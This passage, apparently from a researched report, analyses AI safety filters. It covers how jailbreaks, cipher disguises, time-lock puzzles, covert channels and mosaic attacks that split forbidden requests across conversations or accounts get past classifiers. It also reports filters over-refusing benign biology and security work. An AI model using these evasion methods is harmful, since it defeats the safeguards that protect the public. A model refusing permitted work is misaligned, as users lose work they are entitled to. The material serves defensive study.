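The 95% catch rate in the example is also optimistic because it describes a fixed set of attempts, while a real attacker who is blocked can try again. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 tries would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a string of blocked requests may draw attention to the account. Still, the catch rate for a single request is a poor guide to how well a filter holds against someone who keeps changing their approach, so developers also measure how long a skilled attacker needs to get through.

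### How long a break takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried to break the safeguards of leading AI companies since 2023, usually in cooperation with them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

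The same report contains the best argument for filters. Its testers used requests related to biological misuse to compare two leading models released six months apart. They broke the older model in about 10 minutes with an already public technique. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours of expert work, roughly forty times the effort, and required a new technique.

Filters don't account for all of the improvement, because companies had also improved how they trained models to refuse and how quickly they repaired known weaknesses. A comparison within a single model shows the effect of targeted protection more clearly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) reported that his team needed about five hours to break one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes to break it on other harmful topics. Davies attributed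 the difference to the effort companies had put into protecting a few kinds of request, for example with separate classifiers or additional training.

Greater capability alone does not seem to protect a model. The Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker filter does not. Resistance also varies widely between companies. In Davies's examples, recent models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break.

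How much safety seven hours provides is debatable. A novice would probably need far longer than the Institute's experts, and the delay gives a company more chances to notice the attempts. But once one expert has found a universal jailbreak and shared it, others can use it until the company fixes the weakness, so the seven hours may delay only the first attacker. Davies called the measure rough, and he expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved.

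The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. On this view, a filter can be worth having even if experts eventually break it. But the same evidence gives little support to a company that needs its filter to hold against every expert from the day of release.

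### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic needed a much broader filter for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but a security specialist and a criminal may both ask how to break into a particular server. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cyber filter follows the January design, in which a probe reads all traffic and a classifier examines whatever the probe flags. To train it, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks written by automated red-teamers. It emphasised long tasks that the model carries out largely on its own, because these would allow abuse on a large scale.

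After the launch, Anthropic explained what the cyber filter should do with four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malicious software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until there are better ways to confirm who is asking |
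| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

"Dual use" activities can serve both attack and defence. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. The low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks belong to this margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

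The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. An attacker who slightly shifts what the filter accepts may only get answers to requests inside the margin, which other models would have answered anyway. Anthropic says the bypass that led to the June suspension was of this kind. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

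Anthropic at first blocked nearly everything in biology. This made filtering easier, because recognising that a text is about biology is simpler than judging whether it is dangerous. A network administrator does something similar by closing a port instead of inspecting each connection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that OpenAI has used a quick check for biological topics as the first stage of its filter, but there a match leads to a closer examination instead of an immediate block.

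This caution inconvenienced users. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The proportion was higher among people who work in the affected fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the switch on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of the January design, because a session may contain many exchanges and Fable 5's filters cover many more topics.

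The cyber filter was very effective against users who did not try to disguise their requests. In a test that asked the model to write exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It did so after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so in many cases the model had already done some work on the task.

Anthropic also had an automated attacker attempt simple offensive tasks, such as encrypting files on a remote server, for up to 400 turns. The attacker started over or backtracked whenever the filter blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks.

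Human testers spent over 1,000 hours in an external bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It therefore relies on detecting attacks in progress as well as on the filter.

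### Narrower filters for newer models

Since the launch, Anthropic has tried to block less without letting more harm through. This is difficult in biology, for example, because legitimate research can involve dangerous materials, and someone planning a weapon can present their work as research of this kind. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood pressure drug captopril, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

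Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company changed its biology classifier in August. It rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks then fell by about 85% in its tests. Patients trying to understand a lab result and students with textbook questions should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate.

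For the next model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber filter intervenes about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users may now ask Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so part of the drop comes from looser rules rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks than its predecessor. The filter still triggers more readily than the one on Claude Opus 5.

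Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The term comes from a scale that Anthropic drafted with other companies after the June suspension. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort a working attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The sum of the four ratings sets a minimum severity, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

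This makes severity depend on the circumstances. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would add nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A technique that only a trusted researcher knows also gets a lower total than the same technique on a public website. Even when no jailbreak is rated critical, there may be several less serious ones, or a powerful one that has not yet spread.

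OpenAI has put more emphasis on the model's own refusals. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes new training that makes the model significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. OpenAI also tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses have not returned. The overview gives no rates for blocked or missed requests, so we can't use it to compare Astra with Anthropic's filters.

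Astra can also refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people may get different answers to the same question, because the decision depends on what the company knows about the user as well as on the text.

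## Tunnelling and content the filter cannot read

A firewall that allows one kind of traffic can't easily stop people from sending other kinds inside that traffic. Engineers call this tunnelling. Some programs tunnel to get past a firewall, but many do it because almost every network allows web traffic.

### Traffic inside other traffic

The small company's ruleset described earlier left port 80 open to all outgoing connections, on the assumption that they would carry web pages. But a web request has a few lines of labels and a body that can hold any data. A file-sharing program can put its messages in the body, and a matching program outside the network can unpack them. This traffic looks like web browsing to the firewall.

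The Jericho Forum used tunnelling as an argument against relying on the perimeter. TaoSecurity's blog post *The Jericho Forum* quotes the forum's white paper as saying that many protocols already ran inside web traffic and that "arbitrary tunnelling is possible". The blogger thought machines should be able to defend themselves, but also wanted to keep the perimeter. If a machine's own defences are its only protection, an intruder who takes it over meets no further obstacle. A firewall that closes most ports also at least forces a tunnelling program to use the few that remain open, where an administrator can look for it.

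The Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address for a name such as example.com, is one of those routes. Companies rarely block these lookups, because almost nothing works without them. If the company's own DNS server doesn't have the address stored, it sends the lookup to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can read the names that people look up under the domain. A malicious program can therefore put a fragment of a stolen file in the first part of a name under an attacker's domain and look it up. The lookup delivers the fragment to the attacker, even though the program never connects directly to an outside machine.

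Sending data out through DNS lookups is slow because a DNS name can hold only about 250 characters. If each lookup carries 100 bytes, a ten-megabyte file takes 100,000 lookups, and an administrator who counts lookups will probably notice. A stolen password fits in one lookup, so the slowness protects a company less when the attacker has less data to get out.

### Opening encrypted traffic

Firewalls that read contents can detect many tunnels, but not if the contents are encrypted. When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, the two agree on a key that the firewall doesn't have. The firewall can still tell which machines are communicating and how much they send.

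To read the rest, a company has to split the connection in two. An inspection product at the edge of the network acts as the website to the employee's browser, and as the browser to the website. It decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. Browsers normally warn users about this kind of interception. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explains that administrators avoid the warnings by installing a certificate on every device so that its browser trusts the product.

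The product can then read an employee's bank statements and medical messages as well as any stolen files. It can also make the connection less secure. The browser can verify only its own link to the product, so it has to rely on the product to check the website's identity and to use strong encryption on the link to the website. In 2017 researchers reported that eleven of twelve inspection products for company networks weakened the connections they inspected, five of them doing so severely, and that none made a connection more secure.

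Inspection also removes only the outer layer of encryption. If a program encrypts a file before putting it into a web request, the product can open the request but has no key to decrypt the file. The company can let unreadable data through, or block it and inconvenience employees who send password-protected documents for good reasons. An AI company faces the same choice when its output filter can't decode a piece of text.

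### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described a general form of this problem long before companies had firewalls. A customer gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that the data can't reach the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can see wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

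The operating system can stop the program from sending its owner a message or leaving a file for the owner. But the owner also has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use. Another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed and read them as ones and zeros.

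Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for routes like the changes in speed, which nobody designed to carry information. He called the bill a legitimate channel because it is supposed to carry information, though not the customer's secrets. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak, but he considered this impractical. He proposed instead letting the customer determine what goes into both kinds of channel. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system would keep the program's effect on the machine to the customer's specification, slowing the program down if necessary. He expected this to be inefficient, so he also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable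 performance penalty.

An AI service's answer can carry a hidden second message, as the bill can in Lampson's example. A strict format would make a chatbot much less useful, since people use it for long answers in free wording. Glukhov and colleagues nevertheless consider a service that returns only texts built from templates the developer has approved in advance, and they accept that this would greatly restrict the model. Lampson's program leaks because its owner wrote it to do so, whereas a chatbot usually needs the user to tell it how to disguise its answer.

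### Permitting everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer. They also assume that a transformed text is as harmful as the original if the recipient can undo the transformation. From these premises they prove that a filter has to permit every text or none if it sees only the answer and has no information about which transformations the user can undo.

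Suppose an office is planning a surprise party in the garden. The office chatbot knows this but must not tell the guest of honour. It can give only four answers, and its filter blocks the word "garden". Before asking, the guest tells the chatbot to swap two of the answers.

| Words the guest swaps | Chatbot's real answer | What the filter sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | garden | garden |
| garden and kitchen | garden | kitchen |
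| garden and library | garden | library |
| garden and roof | garden | roof |

In the last three rows, the guest reverses the swap and learns the secret. The filter can't block "kitchen" just in the cases where it means "garden", because the word is the same either way. It would have to block all four answers to guarantee that the secret stays hidden.

The general proof works in the same way. For any text that the filter allows and any text that it forbids, some reversible transformation swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. A user who knows this transformation can have the model compose the forbidden text and send the allowed one in its place. By the second premise, the allowed text is now as harmful as the forbidden one, so the filter should have blocked it. The same reasoning applies to every allowed text, so a filter that forbids even one text has to forbid them all. The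 set P of permissible texts is therefore either empty or contains every possible text.

The proof requires only that a suitable transformation exists, but a real attacker has to find one. The guest could choose a swap because there were only four possible answers. An attacker who wants instructions they have never seen can't choose a transformation that turns those instructions into a particular innocent paragraph. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and expect attackers to use general methods such as encryption instead. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block, although this would annoy users who work with encoded data.

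Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict form of the theorem doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the prompt. In the example, such a filter would see the guest asking for the swap. The exchange classifiers that Anthropic developed later are therefore exempt, though they may still miss users who combine separately harmless answers into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues also describe how a user and a model could agree on a secret key using a standard cryptographic method. The filter could then read the whole conversation, including the key exchange, and still be unable to decode the answer. But few people have an innocent reason to exchange keys with a chatbot, so a filter could block such a conversation without decoding it.

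### Judging what a program will do

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument concerns answers that contain computer code. It rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

If a program runs a long calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ever finishes, a filter can't tell whether the program is harmful without knowing whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs. Reading the prompt as well as the output doesn't solve this problem.

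Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but note that antivirus companies struggle to judge programs in practice. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows more precisely what theorems like Rice's rule out. It proves that, for a model that can produce every possible text, an error-free filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action does not.

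If the model's answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a list of the forbidden answers would in principle give an error-free filter, though there may be no practical way to write the list. This doesn't hold in the party example, where no filter worked even with four possible answers. Amer and colleagues explain that they assume a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas Glukhov's theorem makes a text's harmfulness depend on what its recipient can decode.

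Amer and colleagues also show that a filter can make infinitely many errors and still have a tiny error rate in ordinary use. But attackers don't choose their requests the way ordinary users do. Suppose that a share α of requests comes from attackers, that an attacker's request succeeds with probability σ, and that each success causes harm of at least λ. The expected harm per request is then at least

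α × σ × λ,

however small the average error rate is. If one request in a million comes from an attacker and a tenth of those succeed, a service with ten million requests a day will suffer one success a day on average.

Once the program is running, a monitor that checks each action before it happens can stop all the harmful ones and no others, provided that its designers can list the harmful actions and no action bypasses it. The monitor doesn't help if the harm lies in the meaning of text that the program delivers to a reader.

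### Puzzles that take too long to solve

A prompt filter is usually smaller and faster than the model it protects, because it has to check all the traffic at a reasonable cost. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that attackers can exploit this difference. They argue that giving the filter as much computing power as the model would be an odd solution, because the company could then use the filter in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

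Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. The sender can lock a message quickly, but anybody else needs a predetermined amount of computing to open it. In the standard version, the solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two primes that only the sender knows. Everyone else has to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder after each step. Cryptographers believe that without the primes there is no way to skip steps or to share the work among many computers.

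A small example shows the sender's advantage. Let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who squares ten times modulo 77 gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 and keeps the remainder, 4. The solution is 2^4 = 16. With large primes and millions of squarings, the sender's work remains short while the solver's grows in proportion to t.

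In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle as the key, and sets t so that the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not. A string of random-looking numbers might arouse suspicion, so the attacker hides it in the wording of an ordinary prompt. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The program that writes the prompt uses the encrypted request in place of those numbers. The model in the proof can recover the numbers from the wording, solve the puzzle and answer the request. No filter that is much faster than this model can tell the prompt from an innocent one.

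Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result in which the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. In these versions, the filter can even have more computing power than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption.

A much simpler experiment confirms that filters can be weaker than their models in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley and his colleagues got forbidden requests past the filters of Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a simple substitution cipher that the models could decode but the filters could not. A somewhat better filter could learn to read such a cipher, but it still could not open a time-lock puzzle in time.

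The magazine's title overstates the theorem, which proves that some models exist that no fast external filter can protect, not that Gemini or Claude is one of them. Ordinary models don't recover random numbers from the wording of a prompt and look for puzzles in them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses become real ones. For example, a supposedly theoretical flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network allowed a thief to take more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason to take such results seriously, but it doesn't make this attack likely. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do.

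### Harm that nobody recognises in advance

An output filter can miss harmful content even though it has access to the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove a theorem about output filters that, unlike their theorem about prompt filters, doesn't require the filter to be weaker than the model. For any model, they construct another whose answers have harmful consequences but look the same as the original's to every practical filter, including filters that run for longer than the model. The constructed model writes a time-lock puzzle into its answer instead of solving one. A puzzle that takes very long to solve can still be written quickly, so the model can include one that no practical filter has time to solve.

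In the proof, a "harmfulness oracle" with unlimited computing time opens the puzzle. The oracle represents what happens when somebody acts on the answer. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, interpret the construction as a covert channel through which the model sends the oracle a message that the filter can't read. They point out that this requires a problem that is hard for the filter but not for the oracle.

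A chatbot's user normally has no such advantage over the filter. Somebody who asked for dangerous instructions would receive a puzzle they couldn't solve either, unless they already shared a secret with the model. The theorem is therefore less relevant to these users than to answers whose harm is hard for anyone to recognise beforehand. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that reduces costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

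### What disguise costs the attacker

These proofs don't measure how much work an attacker needs to find a disguise, or how good the model's answer is when a disguise is used. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every possible prompt. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the prompts that work. Vassilev therefore wants defenders to keep finding and repairing weaknesses until a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. This approach and Lampson's suggestion of limiting the rate of a leak both allow for some leakage.

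Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 suggested that disguising content already reduced the model's ability to answer correctly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the model normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, both of which split up the request and disguised the answer. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, which means the first attack left the model with little of its ability.

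Newer models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, another study from Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. These are the results for GPQA Diamond, averaged over all the jailbreaks:

| Model | Normal score | Score under jailbreaks | Share of normal score lost |
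|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Across all five tests, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Weaker models often failed to decode the question. We can't compare these figures directly with those for Opus 4, because the attacks were different and Zhu and colleagues counted the best result from ten ways of asking each question. Within their own tests, though, stronger models clearly tended to lose less. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better under jailbreaks than Opus 4.5 did without them.

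The averages include many disguises that a good filter would catch. Zhu and colleagues also applied the jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and checked the results with Anthropic's latest classifier. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the requests through, while most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever succeeded. Those ciphers still reduced the models' performance by roughly a third.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, leaves the question readable and searches for additional text that misleads the classifier. It got 92% to 100% of the requests through and reduced the model's performance by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a company shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when it argues that the model is safe to release.

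Performance still fell on harder tasks. On questions about planning cloning experiments, even Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals long biology tasks that required tools and several steps. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. The model stayed in cipher in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher, so a filter could have read much of the work. The researchers think a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the model's ability.

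## Harm assembled from pieces that each pass

A filter that could decode every disguise could still miss harmful material if it judged each item separately. An attacker can split something forbidden into parts that are harmless on their own, get each part through, and reassemble them on the other side. Networks and databases had this problem decades before chatbots did.

### Split packets and slow leaks

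Networks often cut a large packet into fragments, which the receiving computer puts back together. An inspection program that checks each fragment separately can miss a forbidden word that is split between two of them. The obvious remedy is to reassemble the fragments before inspecting them.

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that reassembling fragments before inspecting them may not be enough. They studied intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network's traffic for signs of attack. Suppose one is looking for the word "garden". One fragment contains "gar", and two others are both labeled for the position after it, one containing "lic" and the other "den". Some operating systems keep the fragment that arrives first, and others keep the later one. If the detection system and the receiving computer follow different rules, the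 detection system can assemble "garlic" while the computer assembles "garden". Ptacek and Newsham tested four leading commercial products and got past all of them with tricks of this general kind.

A system that only monitors network traffic has to predict how each receiving machine will reassemble fragments. A firewall in the path of the traffic can reassemble them and forward only the reassembled version. An exchange classifier does something similar when it evaluates a whole conversation. But a user can combine answers from separate conversations on their own computer, where the developer can't observe or control the process.

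An attacker can also spread the pieces over time. The ten-megabyte file in the earlier DNS example took 100,000 lookups, which would stand out if they all happened in one afternoon. Over 200 days they come to 500 a day, few enough to get lost among an office's ordinary lookups. An administrator would have to add up months of traffic to notice, and many companies don't keep their logs that long.

### Secrets in permitted statistics

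A personnel database may let managers look up the total salary of a group of employees but never one person's salary. If a manager looks up the total for all ten people in a department, $520,000, and the total for the nine who have worked there for more than a year, $470,000, the difference is the newcomer's salary, $50,000. The database permits both queries, and neither total reveals that salary on its own.

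A ban on queries about small groups doesn't help here, because both groups are fairly large. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in 1979 that users can usually get around such limits by adding people to a small group and subtracting the added people's total afterwards. The database's owner can instead keep a record of earlier queries and refuse any new one that would complete the calculation. But two managers can ask one question each and compare notes. If the owner treats all managers as one person to prevent this, the database will soon refuse many harmless questions.

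### Mosaic prompts

Glukhov and colleagues described the AI version of this problem in *LLM Censorship*, the same paper that contains the surprise-party theorem. A complex text w consists of simpler expressions e₁, …, eₙ and a structure S that combines them:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).

In a "mosaic prompt" attack, the user requests the pieces of a harmful output in separate conversations and then combines them. A malicious program, for example, may consist largely of functions that ordinary programs also need. A filter that checks one answer at a time can apply its rules correctly and still miss the attack, because every answer is permissible. Better classifiers and stricter word lists don't help. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his fiction, robots that may not harm humans each carry out one innocent-looking step of a poisoning.

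The attack works only if the user knows S. Any chatbot will supply all the letters in a dangerous document, for example, but only somebody who already has the document knows how to arrange them. The user needs to know less when the pieces are larger, so Glukhov and colleagues think the risk has to be judged case by case. They also suggest that a user might be able to get the structure from the model.

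Later experiments have weakened this limit by letting a second model supply the structure. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a small model without refusals on the attacker's side. It divided 491 forbidden programming tasks related to cyberattacks into requests for a commercial service, which refused the tasks when asked directly. For 262 of the tasks, just over half, the service's answers fitted together into a working program that the small model couldn't write alone. The attacker therefore doesn't always need to understand how the pieces fit.

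### One bit at a time

Glukhov and colleagues also consider the most restrictive filter that still lets a model communicate. Suppose it permits only two replies, "yes" and "no". Each reply can carry one bit, the smallest unit of information. A text of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, contains 16,000 bits, so in principle a user can extract it in 16,000 replies. With N permitted replies, each carries log₂ N bits, and the number needed is

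16,000 / log₂ N.

If the filter permits 16 different replies, the user must collect 4,000 replies, but only 2,000 if it permits 256. Permitting only one reply would prevent the model from leaking anything, but would also prevent it from giving users any information.

In practice, the model would have to agree to write the forbidden text and write it identically every time, since bits from different versions don't fit together. It would also have to convert the text into bits without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attack assumes a weak input filter, because the user has to explain the scheme in the request. At one request every ten seconds, 16,000 replies would take about 44 hours of continuous requests, which anyone counting them would notice.

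Counting requests is much less useful against an ordinary mosaic attack, which may need only a few. To catch such an attack, a company has to work out what the answers reveal when combined.

### Measuring what many answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this kind of harm. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary", such as somebody using a jailbreak, tries to make the model produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something forbidden and doesn't need any single answer to contain it.

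An inferential adversary's success is a matter of degree. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the service, and p₁ the probability after reading all the service's replies. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown. It is the same for an attacker who goes from 10% to 90% as for one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, although the second still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by p₁ corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first attacker's leakage is 1.98 and the second's is 0.02. Because p₁ reflects everything the attacker has read, the measure covers a set of answers even if none of them is harmful by itself.

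The researchers tested this on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a filter, Llama Guard 3, classed as unsafe. A small model, acting as the attacker, typically asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, six simpler questions and then answered the original multiple-choice question itself. Llama Guard checked the simpler questions and the replies. For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps revising its prompts to another.

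| Attacker's model | Subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | p-value | Flags per attack, split / jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 0.34 / 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 | 0.30 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 0.03 / 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.11 / 0.58 |

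Splitting leaked more on average in all four comparisons and set off the filter less often. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, so the difference in the second comparison could easily be due to chance. The jailbreak was at a disadvantage because it had to get a direct answer to a question that the filter was certain to recognise. Picking the right answer on a multiple-choice test is also far easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

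### The information bound

The same paper asks what a service would have to do to guarantee safety against inferential adversaries. It would have to keep the expected leakage below a limit for every forbidden question, every set of k requests and every attacker it considers, whatever they already know. Glukhov and colleagues call this "information censorship". If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, they prove that k answers together leak at most

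k × ε + (a term for connections between the answers).

The last term is needed because two answers that each reveal little can reveal a great deal together, as the two salary totals do. The term is zero if the answers are independent given the secret.

To meet the limit, the service can answer at random. It gives the real answer with probability

t = ε / (the most that one answer could leak),

or always if this is more than 1, and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. Suppose a company wants to limit total leakage to 1 over 100 requests, and the worst single answer leaks 0.5. If the connecting term is zero, ε is 0.01 and t is 0.02. The service then answers about two requests in a hundred.

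The service treats honest users the same way, so it keeps only 2% of its usefulness wherever it applies the method. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Whatever method the service uses, it can teach honest users a lot only if their subject is sufficiently separate from the forbidden one, or if its answers make an attacker more confident of a permissible conclusion. A scheme that hardly affects a poetry student might therefore still keep a toxicology student from learning much.

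The approach comes from research on privacy. Organisations once thought they could make personal records anonymous by removing names, until researchers identified people from combinations of other details. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, adds enough random noise to published statistics that any one person's data has little effect on them. Statistics remain useful when they are slightly inaccurate, but a chatbot that withholds 98 answers in 100 isn't useful. A company would also struggle to apply the formula, because it would have to know what every likely attacker already believes and how much each answer would change that. The bound explains why a perfect guarantee sacrifices so much usefulness, but it isn't a practical way to design a service.

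### Looking across requests

A company that can't limit what each answer reveals can still look for patterns in what a user asks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that misuse is often spread across requests that each look harmless. They cite fraudsters who used AI at each stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Honest applicants also ask for cover letters and answers to interview questions, so only the whole sequence was suspicious.

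Their benchmark needed questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer, and only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates qualified. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, ordinary jailbreaks worked better than splitting. Splitting therefore seems most useful against the models that are best at refusing, and developers who improve their defences against jailbreaks should expect attackers to use it more.

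A developer can respond by judging each user's new requests together with their old ones. This fails if the attacker uses several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack on security puzzles. A weaker model, which solved none of the puzzles alone, directed several copies of GPT-5.2, each given only a small part of the job. Together they solved 37% to 40% of the puzzles. An ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about a fifth of these attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that split the work within a single conversation.

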